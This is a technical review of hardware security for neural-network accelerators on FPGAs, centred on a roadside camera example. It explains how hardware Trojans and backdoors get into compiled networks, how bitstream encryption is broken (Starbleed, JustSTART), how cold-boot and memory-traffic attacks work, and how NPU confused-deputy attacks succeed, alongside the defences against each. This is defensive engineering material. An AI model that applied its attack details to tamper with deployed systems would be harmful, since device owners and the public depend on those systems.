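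Whether comparing outputs reveals the split backdoor depends on who trained the model. In one CIFAR-10 test, the altered weights lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.9% to 91.1%, so the predicted class must have changed for at least 1.8% of them. An owner who kept the original model could easily see this, but one who downloaded an already altered model would have only that version to compare against and would see no change.

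Engineers can run the first comparisons in simulation before they build a bitstream. *FireBridge* (2026) found that, for accelerators generated by hls4ml, its simulator had a shorter run time and used less memory than FPGA prototyping at every network size that fitted the board. But simulation can't reveal logic that a later tool adds, so the buyer should repeat the comparison on the board.

### Rebuilding the design and reading the code

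A build is reproducible if the same source files and settings always produce the same result. Two people can then build the camera's bitstream on separate machines and compare the files. They need identical versions of every tool, and they have to ignore details such as the date stored in the file. The comparison requires a second machine and some setup.

A mismatch would reveal tampering on one of the machines, but the comparison would miss a Trojan that a rogue developer put into the official FINN release, because both machines would build the same malicious circuit. Building with an older release as well, and accounting for every difference in the generated code, would partly address this.

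Reading the generated C++ is the most direct check against the FINN attack. The altered compiler adds new definitions, an extra buffer and an extra processing step to the code for the last layer. The added code counts pictures, which a classification layer doesn't need to do, so an engineer who compares the file with one from a clean copy of FINN should find it quickly. Without a clean copy, someone has to read and understand all the generated code, which could take days. An attacker can make this harder by giving the additions innocent-looking names.

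Buyers can seldom do any of this with licensed blocks. Xilinx publishes the DPU's source only in encrypted form, so an honest buyer cannot read it. Warnecke and colleagues cite published weaknesses in the encryption standard that let someone recover the source, change it and encrypt it again, so the encryption may not stop an attacker. They suggest that makers of critical systems either control the whole design process tightly or publish all the design sources for independent review. Neither approach protects against a factory that swaps in a different circuit.

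### Netlist analysis

Synthesis turns a design into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Researchers have trained machine-learning models to pick out the parts of a netlist that look like Trojans. In theory, this could help a buyer check a block whose source they can't read.

The results so far are mixed. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) criticized the public test circuits for being far smaller than real chips, and instead generated Trojan-like patterns in large netlists. Representative detectors of the leading type failed to find these patterns. The same researchers then proposed their own detector in *ADVERSARIAL* (2026). It rewrites the netlist using only two-input AND gates and inverters, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of connections, so it can handle large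 designs. They report a clear separation between Trojan and ordinary logic. This result is encouraging, but a buyer should wait for independent tests, preferably on neural-network accelerators.

A buyer who has only a bitstream must reconstruct the netlist before looking for hidden logic. Warnecke and colleagues call this tedious, and they consider the next step, recognising malicious logic in an unfamiliar design, infeasible in practice.

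### Formal equivalence checking

Formal equivalence checking compares two versions of a design over all possible inputs, whereas testing tries only some. The tool feeds the same inputs to both versions, and a solver program either finds an input that makes their outputs differ or proves that none exists.

Chip designers routinely use commercial tools to check that a netlist matches its source code. This check would catch a Trojan added during synthesis, but it would miss the FINN attack, because the Trojan is already in the source code and the two therefore match. Catching that attack requires a comparison with something the attacker couldn't alter, such as the original trained network.

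*EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can do this by comparing a netlist directly with a description in PyTorch, the software in which many people train networks. In the paper's example, the circuit multiplied two pairs of 8-bit numbers and added the products. The tool proved that this version was correct and found a mistake in the 32-bit version, which handled negative numbers differently from the PyTorch description. The result is useful, but the example involves only two multiplications, and the camera's network performs nearly 60 million per picture.

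To check a circuit with memory, the tool makes a copy of its logic for each of *k* clock cycles and proves that the two designs agree over that period. It therefore misses hidden logic triggered by a counter that runs for more than *k* cycles, just as a test of *k* pictures misses a trigger that waits for more than *k* pictures. The camera's accelerator takes in a new picture about every 50,000 cycles, so checking even five pictures would need about 250,000 copies of the logic.

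If an engineer could prove that the last layer carries no information over from one picture to the next, that would rule out a counter of any length. Ahmed and colleagues leave evaluating checkers that could do this to future work. A 2025 survey by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, found that techniques for checking a design before manufacture scale poorly and that no standard platform exists for testing the security of accelerators. A buyer therefore can't ask a vendor for a recognised certificate.

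### Tampering that leaves the logic correct

Even a perfect equivalence check would miss some sabotage. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, simulated an attack in which a factory or circuit-block vendor swaps the input wires of selected adders. Because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, every output is still correct at first, and the circuit hardly grows. But some transistors spend more time under electrical stress and slow down sooner, until the adder is too slow to finish on time. After four simulated years, image networks had lost 51% of their accuracy on average. The attack concerns the physical layout of a fixed chip, so it matters less for circuits that a customer loads into an FPGA.

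Problems like this appear only once the device is in use, which is a reason to monitor it after installation. Swarup Bhunia, who co-wrote HAMLOCK, told Help Net Security (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*) that tracking a model's internal behaviour as it runs can be very effective against backdoors. Warnecke and colleagues are less keen, because monitoring the activations takes a lot of extra computation, which defeats the purpose of an accelerator.

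The camera could use a lighter version. Its accelerator is busy only 1.5% of the time, so software could feed it a stored picture every few seconds and raise an alarm if the answer changed. This would use almost no extra power and would soon expose a persistent Trojan of the kind Ahmed and colleagues built, and in time a periodic one. It would miss a backdoor that responds only to a patch in the picture.

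## Keeping the stored model and the FPGA configuration secret and intact

Even a bitstream with no hidden logic needs protection once it leaves the build machine. The roadside camera will load it from flash at every startup for perhaps ten years, and no unauthorized person should be able to copy or replace it in that time.

### Where the weights are readable

When the camera powers up, the boot ROM, a small program fixed in the Zynq's silicon, copies a first-stage boot loader from flash into the chip. That loader, or Linux later, sends the bitstream to the configuration engine, a fixed circuit that configures the FPGA fabric. The weights then stay in lookup tables and BRAM until the power goes off.

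In a DPU system, software copies the model file from flash to DRAM, and the engine fetches weights from there for every picture. Without encryption, someone holding the device could read the weights at these points:

| Moment | Weights on the chip (the camera) | Weights in DRAM (a DPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Power off | In the flash chip | In the flash chip |
| Start-up | On the wires from flash, and in DRAM if Linux loads the bitstream | On the wires from flash, then in DRAM |
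| Running | On no external wire | On the memory wires, for every picture |
| Just after power-off | Nowhere but flash | In DRAM, as a fading copy |

An attacker may not need a device. Ender, Moradi and Paar (2021) point out in *The Unpatchable Silicon* that some makers offer firmware for download, from which an attacker can extract the bitstream.

### Encryption, signatures and secure boot

The camera needs both encryption, which keeps a bitstream secret, and authentication, which detects changes to it. An attacker can alter an encrypted file without being able to read it if the chip doesn't authenticate it, and anyone with a flash reader can copy the weights from a signed file that isn't encrypted.

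A chip can authenticate a file using either a message authentication code (MAC) or a digital signature, such as RSA. A MAC is a short tag that the same secret key both creates and checks. With a digital signature, the maker signs the file with a private key and the chip checks it with a public one, so a thief who extracts every secret from the chip still can't sign a new file.

Secure boot applies these checks in sequence. The boot ROM checks the first-stage loader's signature with a public key whose fingerprint the maker has burned into the chip. The loader then checks the bitstream and the next program, and so on up to Linux. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the device also needs a version counter that can only increase.

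One unchecked step in the boot sequence can defeat the other protections. Ender and colleagues describe a flaw that the security company F-Secure found in the encrypt-only boot mode of Zynq UltraScale+ chips. The chip didn't authenticate the loader's header, so an attacker could change an address in it and possibly run their own code. The boot mode that uses RSA signatures does authenticate the header.

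Xilinx's 7-series chips store the decryption key in battery-backed memory or in eFUSEs, tiny links that the maker burns permanently. A tamper switch can erase a battery-backed key by cutting its power, but a dead battery erases it too. The maker can load the key only through JTAG, a standard debug port, so a product with battery-backed storage needs that port on its board. With eFUSEs, the maker can load the key on a separate board and leave the port off the product. eFUSEs are therefore more practical for an unattended camera.

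If every camera uses the same key, the operator can send the same encrypted file to all of them. Giving each camera its own key would stop a bitstream forged for one camera from working on the others. It wouldn't protect the weights if a thief decrypted one camera's bitstream, because every camera holds the same weights.

Security features that owners leave unused are also a risk. AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* warns of a ransomware attack in which someone takes over these features to boot their own code or lock the owner out.

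### Starbleed

In 2020, Ender, Moradi and Paar published an attack called Starbleed, which uses the FPGA itself to decrypt a 7-series bitstream, so the attacker doesn't need to find the key.

These chips encrypt a bitstream in chained 16-byte blocks, a method called CBC. To recover a block, the chip decrypts it with AES, the standard cipher, and combines the result with the previous encrypted block using XOR (⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ:

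plaintext block *i* = AES-decrypt(encrypted block *i*) ⊕ encrypted block *i* − 1

Flipping a bit in an encrypted block scrambles that block's contents but flips exactly one bit in the next block. An attacker who knows which command the next block contains can therefore change it into another command without the key. Attackers know this because Xilinx's design software puts the same commands in the same places in every file.

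Ender and colleagues altered a command so that the chip copied a decrypted word of the design into a register meant for a restart address. The chip checked the MAC only at the end of the file and reset itself when the check failed. But that register keeps its contents through a reset, and anyone with access to the configuration port can read it. Each round revealed 32 bits and took 7.9 milliseconds. Reading a complete Kintex-7 bitstream of 53.5 million bits took 3 hours and 42 minutes. They estimated that other chips would take from 18 minutes for a small Spartan-7 to more than 26 hours for a very large Virtex-7.

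A second attack forges bitstreams. Once attackers can make the chip decrypt any block, they can work backwards to build an encrypted file that decrypts to whatever they choose. The MAC's key is inside the encrypted file, so they can choose a new key and calculate a matching tag. The chip then accepts a bitstream containing a hardware Trojan.

Earlier attacks used power measurements or laser equipment to recover the key. Starbleed needs only the encrypted bitstream and access to a configuration port, and it could work remotely if a networked microcontroller configures the FPGA. Xilinx confirmed the flaw in September 2019, a day after hearing of it, and agreed that it could not be patched without changing the silicon.

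The researchers tested Kintex-7, Artix-7 and the older Virtex-6. They concluded that all 7-series FPGAs are vulnerable, because Xilinx's documentation describes no differences between their configuration engines. On Virtex-6, the attack misses two bits in every 32, so the recovered design is incomplete.

### What later families changed

Xilinx's next families, UltraScale and UltraScale+, use an encryption mode with built-in authentication (AES-GCM), offer RSA signatures, and check the bitstream at short intervals during decryption. The original Starbleed attack fails on them. However, the same research group found in *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx UltraScale Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (2022) that a modified version works on chips configured outside the recommended settings.

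Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *JustSTART*, found another break by fuzzing bitstreams, which means feeding the system many slightly altered bitstreams and looking for unexpected behaviour. This revealed a way around the RSA check on UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips. According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024), an attacker can load any bitstream onto a chip that uses RSA authentication without enforcing encryption. The silicon can't be patched, but AMD says that burning an eFUSE to force encryption prevents the attack, so owners have to encrypt even designs they don't mind publishing.

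Design software can also weaken the protection. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024) reports that its Vivado tool sometimes encrypted bitstreams for these multi-layer chips with insecure settings. An attacker could use one of these bitstreams to forge others that a device with the same key would accept.

An assessor should therefore check the fuse settings and tool version as well as the chip family. An UltraScale+ part with signatures on and forced encryption off is not well protected, even though it looks that way on a data sheet.

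### A Zynq-7020 still in service

The camera's Zynq-7020 has 7-series fabric, but the Starbleed researchers didn't test a Zynq-7000 chip. AMD's *Design Security* lists the same AES validation for both families, which suggests they share a decryption circuit. It is safest to assume that a Zynq-7020 relying on encryption alone is vulnerable. Its bitstream has about 32 million bits, so decrypting it at the speed measured on the Kintex-7 would take a little over two hours.

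Unlike the plain 7-series FPGAs, Zynq-7000 chips can check a public-key signature at boot, which should stop an attacker from loading an altered image by the normal route. However, AMD's *Design Advisory for Zynq-7000* (2022) describes a physical attack that might bypass authentication of the first-stage loader. The attacker could then load a malicious image and possibly use the chip to decrypt data.

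Ender and colleagues favour a scheme that the owner can repair. The chip first loads a small signed bitstream containing a decryption circuit, which then decrypts and loads the real design. Other researchers had already built this on a Zynq-7000. If someone finds a flaw in the decryption circuit, the owner can replace it, because it's in the FPGA's reconfigurable fabric.

That approach also has a known weakness. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) reports that a researcher could read decrypted data by shining light through the back of an Artix-7 as the data crossed an internal port. AMD believes Zynq-7000 designs that decrypt in the fabric are exposed in the same way. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) describes a similar attack that works on ordinary encrypted 7-series bitstreams.

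Optical attacks require an opened chip and specialist laboratory equipment. AMD says the 7-series was never meant to keep a bitstream secret from someone with that kind of access. It advises customers to assume that the guarantee does not cover attackers who have physical possession of the device. This advice is of little help to owners of devices installed in exposed places, such as a camera on a pole.

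The operator should still turn on both encryption and signatures, because copying the flash chip is the easiest way to steal the model. The operator should also remove or disable the debug port and fit a switch that detects when the case is opened, but should assume that a capable thief will eventually get the model. Fleet-wide passwords and update-signing keys should never be in the bitstream. If the model is valuable enough to justify a few days of a skilled attacker's time, the operator should move it to a newer chip with the recommended settings.

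### Reading external memory

Bitstream encryption does nothing for weights that the device later puts in DRAM, where a probe on the memory wires can record them.

DRAM also remains readable for a short time after the power goes off, because each bit is stored as a small electrical charge that takes seconds to leak away, and longer in the cold. In a cold-boot attack, someone chills the memory, cuts the power briefly, and restarts the device with software that copies what remains. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) used this attack on a Raspberry Pi connected to Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small USB accelerator, and recovered the network's structure and nearly all of its weights. Encrypting the model file did not prevent this, because a decrypted copy has to exist somewhere before the accelerator can use it.

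Secure boot makes a cold-boot attack harder because the attacker can't easily start software that copies the memory. An attacker could still try moving the chilled memory chip to another board, which is difficult if the chip is soldered down. Encrypting all data sent to DRAM protects against both bus probes and cold-boot attacks, as long as the key stays inside the FPGA or processor.

### Working out a layer's size from encrypted traffic

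Even when all the data in DRAM is encrypted, an attacker with a probe can see each transfer's address and whether it is a read or a write. In *SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar describe a typical accelerator that keeps weights and activations in separate regions of DRAM. The regions are easy to tell apart because the engine only reads the weights, whereas it writes each layer's output and then reads it back as the next layer's input.

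Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, describe a convolutional layer by its number of input channels *C*, output channels *K* and the sizes of its picture and window. If the layer takes in and puts out pictures of *H* by *H* values and uses windows of *R* by *R* weights, then, ignoring biases:

- input values = *C* × *H*²
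- weights = *K* × *C* × *R*²
- output values = *K* × *H*²

Suppose each value takes one byte, each transfer moves 64 bytes, and the engine transfers each value once. During one layer, the attacker counts 1,024 reads from the region that the previous layer wrote, 1,152 reads from the weight region, and 2,048 writes. Multiplying by 64 gives 65,536 input values, 73,728 weights and 131,072 output values.

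There are twice as many output values as input values, so *K* = 2*C*. Substituting this into the formula for the weights gives 2*C*²*R*² = 73,728, so *C* × *R* = 192. A window one value wide would give 192 input channels and *H*² = 341.3, which is impossible because *H* must be a whole number. A window three values wide gives 64 channels and *H*² = 1,024, so *H* is 32. No other window width up to 11 gives whole numbers for both *C* and *H*. The layer therefore turns 64 channels into 128, using 3×3 windows on a 32×32 picture.

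An engine with small buffers reads some data several times, so the attacker has to count distinct addresses instead of transfers. Layers that shrink the image increase the number of possible network structures, but the attacker can rule many of them out because each layer's output must match the next layer's input.

This method reveals the network's structure but not its weights. It doesn't matter for the camera, because the structure of the camera's network is largely public and its layers pass data to each other inside the chip. For an unpublished network on a DPU, hiding the structure would take dummy transfers or shuffled addresses, which use up memory bandwidth.

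### Encrypting memory and detecting old data

Most schemes for accelerators encrypt memory by combining each block with a pad, a string of bits that looks random:

encrypted block = plaintext block ⊕ pad

The chip makes the pad by running AES on the block's address and a version number that goes up with every write. It can calculate the pad while it waits for the data, which hides much of the delay.

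Each block must have its own pad. If the four-bit pad 1011 encrypts the three values 0000, 0000 and 0110, the results are 1011, 1011 and 1101. Zeros are common in neural networks, so an attacker would guess that the most frequent encrypted value, 1011, stands for 0000. That guess reveals the pad, and 1101 ⊕ 1011 gives the third value, 0110.

To detect tampering, the chip stores a message authentication code (MAC) with each block and checks it on every read. An 8-byte MAC on a 64-byte block adds 12.5% to memory traffic.

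A tag alone doesn't stop an attacker from replaying old data. For example, an attacker could record the encrypted results for an empty road, with their valid tags, and write them back when a lorry passes. Including the version number in the tag exposes the replay, as long as the attacker can't also restore the old version number. General-purpose processors have prevented this with an integrity tree, a hierarchy of tags in DRAM whose topmost tag stays on the chip. Each check may require several extra reads.

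### What the protection costs

An accelerator can avoid much of this overhead because it follows the same sequence of steps for every picture. The MGX scheme calculates version numbers on the chip from the accelerator's position in that sequence, so it needs no tree. Securator reduces the overhead further by using XOR to combine all the tags in a layer into one.

Xuan, Wang and colleagues point out in *SeDA* that an attacker could rearrange a layer's blocks without changing the combined tag, because XOR gives the same result in any order. SeDA prevents this by including each block's position in its tag. It also chooses block sizes that fit the way the accelerator divides up each layer.

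The researchers simulated 13 networks on a model of a phone's neural processing unit with 480 KB of on-chip memory. The SGX rows represent the tree-based protection Intel designed for its processors. The energy figures come from the 2026 paper, which extends SeDA and reports the same traffic and delay.

| Scheme | Extra memory traffic | Slowdown | Extra memory energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, 64-byte blocks | 28.3% | 21.1% | 29.7% |
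| SGX, 512-byte blocks | 22–23% | 5.8% | 22.9% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 12.6% | 11.0% | 12.9% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | About 10% | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| SeDA and its 2026 extension | 0.03% | Close to zero | Under 1.6% |

With a single tag per layer, the chip can detect tampering only at the end of the layer, so it should not output a result until all the checks pass.

Neither paper includes simulations of Securator or GuardNN, another secure accelerator, so the table can't be used to rank them. Xuan and colleagues say that GuardNN keeps the trusted part of the system small but still adds substantial memory traffic.

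Encryption circuits also take up area. The 2026 paper lists an AES engine of 9,200 logic gates that encrypts 16 bytes in 11 clock cycles, and one of 78,800 gates that does it in a single cycle. The simulated phone chip can move about 3.6 bytes per cycle to or from memory. If the engines run at the chip's clock speed, three of the smaller ones, with 27,600 gates in total, could encrypt data at that rate. Securator uses four engines in parallel.

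SeDA uses only one encryption engine. It calculates a single pad for a large block, then makes a separate pad for each 16-byte piece by combining the first pad with AES's round keys, which the cipher derives from its main key. This saves area but looks unsafe. If two pieces of a block are both zero, XORing their encrypted versions cancels the shared pad and leaves the XOR of two round keys. If those are neighbouring round keys in AES-128, an attacker can calculate the main key from the result.

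The 2026 version uses random combinations of round keys, which makes the calculation harder but leaves the pads related. Its security argument covers each pad separately, not the relationship between them. This objection is an inference from the published algorithm, not a demonstrated attack. A cautious designer could keep SeDA's tags, which provide the traffic savings, and use enough ordinary AES engines to handle the encryption.

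### When to keep the weights on the chip

Keeping weights out of DRAM protects them from attacks on that memory with the least overhead. The camera's binary weights fit in its BRAM, so they need no memory encryption or tags. AMD's sample DPU network has 5.3 million bytes of weights and biases. Reading them from DRAM once per picture, at 30 pictures per second, takes 159 million bytes per second, and 8-byte tags on 64-byte blocks would add another 20 million.

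On-chip storage is the better choice when the weights fit in the BRAM left over after the layers' buffers and quantising them enough to fit doesn't reduce accuracy too much. With 8-bit weights, the camera's network would no longer fit. The operator would have to buy a larger FPGA or use DRAM with memory encryption, and the larger FPGA may well be cheaper once engineering time is included.

Keeping the weights on the chip leaves the bitstream as the main target, which is a drawback on a Zynq-7020. The pictures still pass through DRAM. Encrypting them there would prevent an attacker from reading them with a probe on the wires, but it would not protect them from malware on the processor cores, because the cores have to read the pictures decrypted.

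## Controlling what software can make the accelerator do

Malware on the processor cores can read decrypted pictures. Because the same cores start the accelerator, the malware can also choose which memory the accelerator reads and overwrites.

### Starting a job

A processor controls an accelerator through registers, small storage cells that it writes to as if they were ordinary memory. Software fills in the registers and then sets a start bit, and the accelerator runs with whatever values are there. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, describes an accelerator on a Zynq-7020, the camera's chip, that multiplies one pair of matrices per job. Its registers are typical:

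| Register | Contents | What a wrong value can do |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Address of the layer's inputs | Feed in some other program's data |
| WGT | Address of the weights | Run the layer with different weights |
| OUT | Address for the result | Overwrite other data |
| M, N, K | Matrix sizes | Read or write past the end of a buffer |
| CTRL | Settings, including a signal on completion | Leave software waiting for a signal |
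| START | Start bit | Run an old job again |

Each job takes 12 writes, two for each address and two for the control settings. The writes cross the bus separately, and the accelerator cannot check whether all 12 belong to the same job.

Suppose a job multiplies a 16×64 matrix of inputs by a 64×32 matrix of weights, and each result takes 4 bytes. The accelerator writes 16 × 32 × 4 = 2,048 bytes, starting at the address in OUT. If software changes OUT, the accelerator overwrites whatever is stored at the new address. If software changes N from 32 to 64, the accelerator writes 4,096 bytes and overwrites whatever follows the buffer.

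Software can read another program's memory the same way, by pointing ACT at it. The accelerator then calculates its result from that program's data. If the weights are an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the result is a copy of the data.

The camera's FINN design doesn't need a memory address for its weights because they are stored on the chip. Its DMA engines still need one address for reading the input image and another for writing the result. If the output address is wrong, the DMA engine could overwrite part of Linux in memory.

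### The accelerator as a confused deputy

The processor's memory-management unit translates every address a program uses and normally blocks those that belong to other programs or to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An accelerator usually reaches DRAM through its own connection, which bypasses that unit.

A confused deputy is a component that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. For example, program A may be barred from reading program B's memory but allowed to submit jobs to an accelerator that can read it.

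In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) investigated how common this weakness is. They built DeputyHunt, a tool that uses a large language model to help extract the details such an attack depends on. It combines static analysis, which examines code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which observes the software as it runs. Using DeputyHunt, they found the attack feasible on six of seven accelerators, which came from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip.

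They estimate that the problem affects more than 128 system-on-chip designs and over 100 million devices. They studied seven accelerators, so these figures presumably count products that contain one of the six vulnerable ones, and a particular product might have extra protection. The paper's abstract doesn't name the accelerator that resisted. An accelerator would resist by design if it tied every command to the process that sent it and blocked addresses outside that process's memory.

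In slides for an earlier talk with the same main title, Danduri traced the weakness to shortcuts that vendors took for speed. The slides use software for NXP chips as an example. Programs write lists of commands into memory that they share with the kernel and the NPU, which avoids some slow calls to the kernel. All programs also share one table of the memory that the NPU can access, and the NPU has no record of which program sent a command. In the demonstration, corrupting four bytes of memory in a legitimate program was enough, so an attacker doesn't need to install a malicious one.

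The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-66425. The New Indian Express covered the study that week without quoting any vendor's response. An acknowledgement doesn't mean a fix exists for a particular chip, so owners have to ask the vendor.

Some NPU flaws are easier to repair than the risk from a shared memory table. Intel (2026) released updates for flaws in its NPU drivers, the kernel software that controls the hardware, that could have let an attacker gain privileges or stop the device from working. A shared memory table is part of how the system works, so removing the risk takes more than correcting one faulty check. Danduri suggests having the driver check every address in every command, but vendors might first have to open up the closed software that builds the commands. NPUs can also have their own software to keep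 updated. *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms* (Zhang, 2023) describes a Samsung phone chip in which a small Arm core runs firmware that controls the NPU.

Danduri and Machiry propose checking memory accesses on demand, and report that this adds an average of about 15% to running time in simulation. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results from papers, lists their overhead as 0.56% for a matrix multiplication and 47.46% for MobileNetV2, a small image network. The larger overhead might be too much for a camera that has to keep up with live video.

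### What the usual defences check

An IOMMU, called an SMMU on Arm chips, is a memory-management unit that checks the addresses used by devices such as an accelerator. The operating system gives it a table of permitted memory, and it blocks access to everything else. This protects the kernel if the table leaves out the kernel's memory, but it doesn't separate programs A and B if one table covers both. It also does little against an attacker who controls the operating system and can rewrite the table. The camera can't use this defence because Zynq-7000 chips have no such unit, although the newer Zynq UltraScale+ chips do.

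An assessor should check the unit's actual settings, because the hardware's configuration can differ from the one the operating system is set up for. For this reason, when The Good Penguin, an embedded-software consultancy, investigated whether a device plugged into an Nvidia Jetson Nano could read the board's memory, its engineers began with the unit's hardware registers.

**Arm TrustZone** splits a chip into a normal world, which runs Linux and ordinary programs, and a secure world for trusted software. The hardware checks which world each access comes from and blocks normal-world access to secure memory and devices. A designer can put an accelerator's registers in the secure world so malware in Linux can't write to them. El-Hadedy cites T-Edge, a system that does this on a Zynq UltraScale+.

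Phones don't usually protect their NPUs this way. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlexServe* that a chip can switch its NPU between worlds, but the driver's internal state can't move with it, so manufacturers leave the NPU in the normal world. A network in the secure world therefore has to run on the processor cores. On the researchers' test board, Llama 3.1 8B needed 30.06 seconds of computation on the cores before it could produce the first word of a reply, compared with 1.94 seconds on the NPU.

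**Trusted execution environments (TEEs)** are isolated areas that stay protected when the main operating system is compromised. TrustZone's secure world is one, and researchers have extended others to cover accelerators. FlexServe adds a small trusted monitor that removes protected memory from the tables of both the operating system and the accelerator's SMMU. Linux can still request the memory back, but can't read it while a protected network is using it. FlexServe began replying about ten times as quickly as a basic TrustZone design, and 2.44 times as quickly as an improved one that could use the NPU. Other programs kept 97.2% of their normal performance.

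*Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer Arm feature that creates isolated regions called realms. According to El-Hadedy, the paper's trusted monitor verifies each accelerator task and writes the start command itself, adding 10% to 16% overhead on FPGA workloads. The camera's older cores don't support realms.

**Per-access filters** sit on the bus and compare each read or write with a list of rules. AKER, one such design, adds one clock cycle to each transaction. A filter can stop an unauthorised circuit from reaching the accelerator, but it can't detect a harmful job made of permitted writes. It also keeps no record of past jobs, so it can't detect when one is replayed.

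These defences can all miss a program that starts the wrong permitted job. *WarpGuard* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose processor selects a neural network, such as an obstacle detector or a navigation aid, and sends it to a graphics processor. An attacker could interfere with that handover while the code on each processor still appeared to run normally. *WarpGuard* checks the execution on both processors together before the robot moves. It relies on the operating system and drivers being uncompromised, so it isn't designed for malware that has taken over the kernel.

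### Approving a whole job at once

El-Hadedy's WADJET is a circuit, called the gate, that checks whether somebody approved a particular job and whether that approval is still unused. The gate sits in the FPGA fabric on the only bus path from the processor to the accelerator's registers. The accelerator needs no changes.

1. **Approve.** A separate board, called the authority, decides which job may run. It writes the list of 12 register values itself, using buffer addresses fixed during setup and matrix sizes that it stores.
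2. **Seal.** The authority adds a sequence number and encrypts the list with Ascon-AEAD128, a standard cipher for small devices. The cipher also produces a tag that reveals any change to the list or its number. The software on the camera's side never has the key.
3. **Deliver.** The processor copies the sealed job into the gate. This takes 51 register writes, including the gate's own start command, compared with 12 for an unprotected job.
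4. **Verify the whole job.** The gate decrypts the list into a holding buffer and checks the tag. No wire leads from the cipher to the accelerator, so unverified values can't slip through.
5. **Use the approval once.** The gate accepts the job only if its sequence number is higher than the last one accepted. It records the new number before it writes anything to the accelerator.
6. **Run.** The gate writes the 12 values in order, with the start bit last. If a write fails partway, the accelerator doesn't start, and nobody can submit that job again.

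The gate accepts a job only if its number is higher than the last one accepted. After job 41, it accepts job 42 but rejects a second copy of it. If job 44 arrives before job 43, job 44 runs and the gate then rejects job 43. Malicious software can therefore prevent an approved job from running, but it can't repeat a job or run an older one after a newer one.

Checking a tag on each write would not stop software from combining the addresses from one approved job with the sizes from another, which could make a large result overflow a small buffer. Every write would still be valid. El-Hadedy tested this in a software model by joining 1,000 pairs of jobs at each of the 11 possible places. With a check on each write, 8,000 of the 11,000 mixtures started a job that nobody had approved. The other 3,000 were harmless because the last three writes are the same in every job. Requiring consecutive numbers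 on the writes stopped the mixed jobs from starting but left some of their values in the registers, while checking the whole job kept those values out too.

### How convincing the tests are

The hardware tests used a PYNQ-Z2 board running SmolLM2, a small language model with 30 layers. Each layer needs seven matrix multiplications, so one pass through the model takes 210 jobs. El-Hadedy ran 100 passes, and the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs.

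The attacks were six kinds of altered job and one kind of repeated job, each tried ten times at all 210 positions. The gate released none of these 14,700 jobs and accepted a fresh approved job after every rejection. It also rejected a job captured before a restart, because the restart had changed the key.

These results mostly confirm that the tag and the sequence check work as intended. Any standard authenticated cipher should reject an altered message, so testing thousands of similar alterations adds little evidence. The release count also comes from the gate's own status register, because the processor can't read the accelerator's registers.

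A formal proof provides stronger evidence than the hardware tests because it covers every possible sequence of bus inputs, including events the tests didn't try, such as a write that arrives while the gate is busy. El-Hadedy also planted 12 faults in the design, one at a time, and the proof failed each time, as it should. The proof applies to the gate's source code, so it wouldn't reveal a hardware Trojan that a later design tool inserted. It also treats the cipher circuit as a black box, which El-Hadedy checked separately against standard test values. The hardware design files aren't public, which makes the work harder for others to check.

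### Delay and area

With a compiled driver, a sealed job takes about 13 microseconds to start, compared with 3 for a direct start. The difference is about 10 microseconds per job, whatever the size of the matrices. For one pass through the language model, the added delay is

210 × 10 microseconds = 2,100 microseconds = 2.1 milliseconds

The accelerator's median running time was 0.72 milliseconds for one type of job and 2.09 milliseconds for the other, so the gate increases running time by between 0.5% and 1.4%.

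That calculation leaves out the time the authority needs to seal a job and send it over the network, which El-Hadedy didn't measure. If each job waited one millisecond for approval, a pass would take another 210 milliseconds, a hundred times the gate's own delay. With the slower Python driver that El-Hadedy used for the main tests, the extra register writes alone took about 0.66 milliseconds per job, or roughly 140 milliseconds per pass.

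El-Hadedy compares the gate's size with that of other FPGA designs, including ShEF and Salus, two systems that authenticate register messages on cloud FPGAs. The last column gives each design's share of the LUTs on the camera's chip:

| Design | What it checks | LUTs | Share of the camera's LUTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKER | Each bus access | 326–730 | 0.6–1.4% |
| WADJET | Each whole job | 3,965 | 7.5% |
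| ShEF, register protection only | Each register message | 12,423 | 23% |
| Salus | The bitstream and each register message | 27,667 | 52% |

The designs protect different things and ran on different chips, so the comparison is approximate. WADJET would fit easily beside the camera's network because it uses no BRAM. Salus would take all the spare LUTs and needs 88 BRAMs, more than twice as many as the network leaves free. The test board for WADJET drew 5.1 W in total, but El-Hadedy didn't measure a version without the gate, so it is unclear how much power WADJET adds. The authority's board also needs power.

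### What WADJET has to trust

The gate protects the accelerator from the operating system, drivers and applications only if four other things are secure:

- The authority approves the right jobs and keeps its key secret.
- The FPGA configuration contains the genuine gate and no second path to the accelerator.
- Trusted boot software loads the gate's key and locks it before any other software runs.
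- Untrusted software can't reset the fabric, change its clock or load another bitstream.

A Zynq-7000 does not meet the last condition by default, because software on the processor can normally do all three. A product would need secure boot and would have to put those controls in TrustZone's secure world. El-Hadedy's prototype relies on the surrounding system for this and uses an ordinary setup program in place of the trusted boot software.

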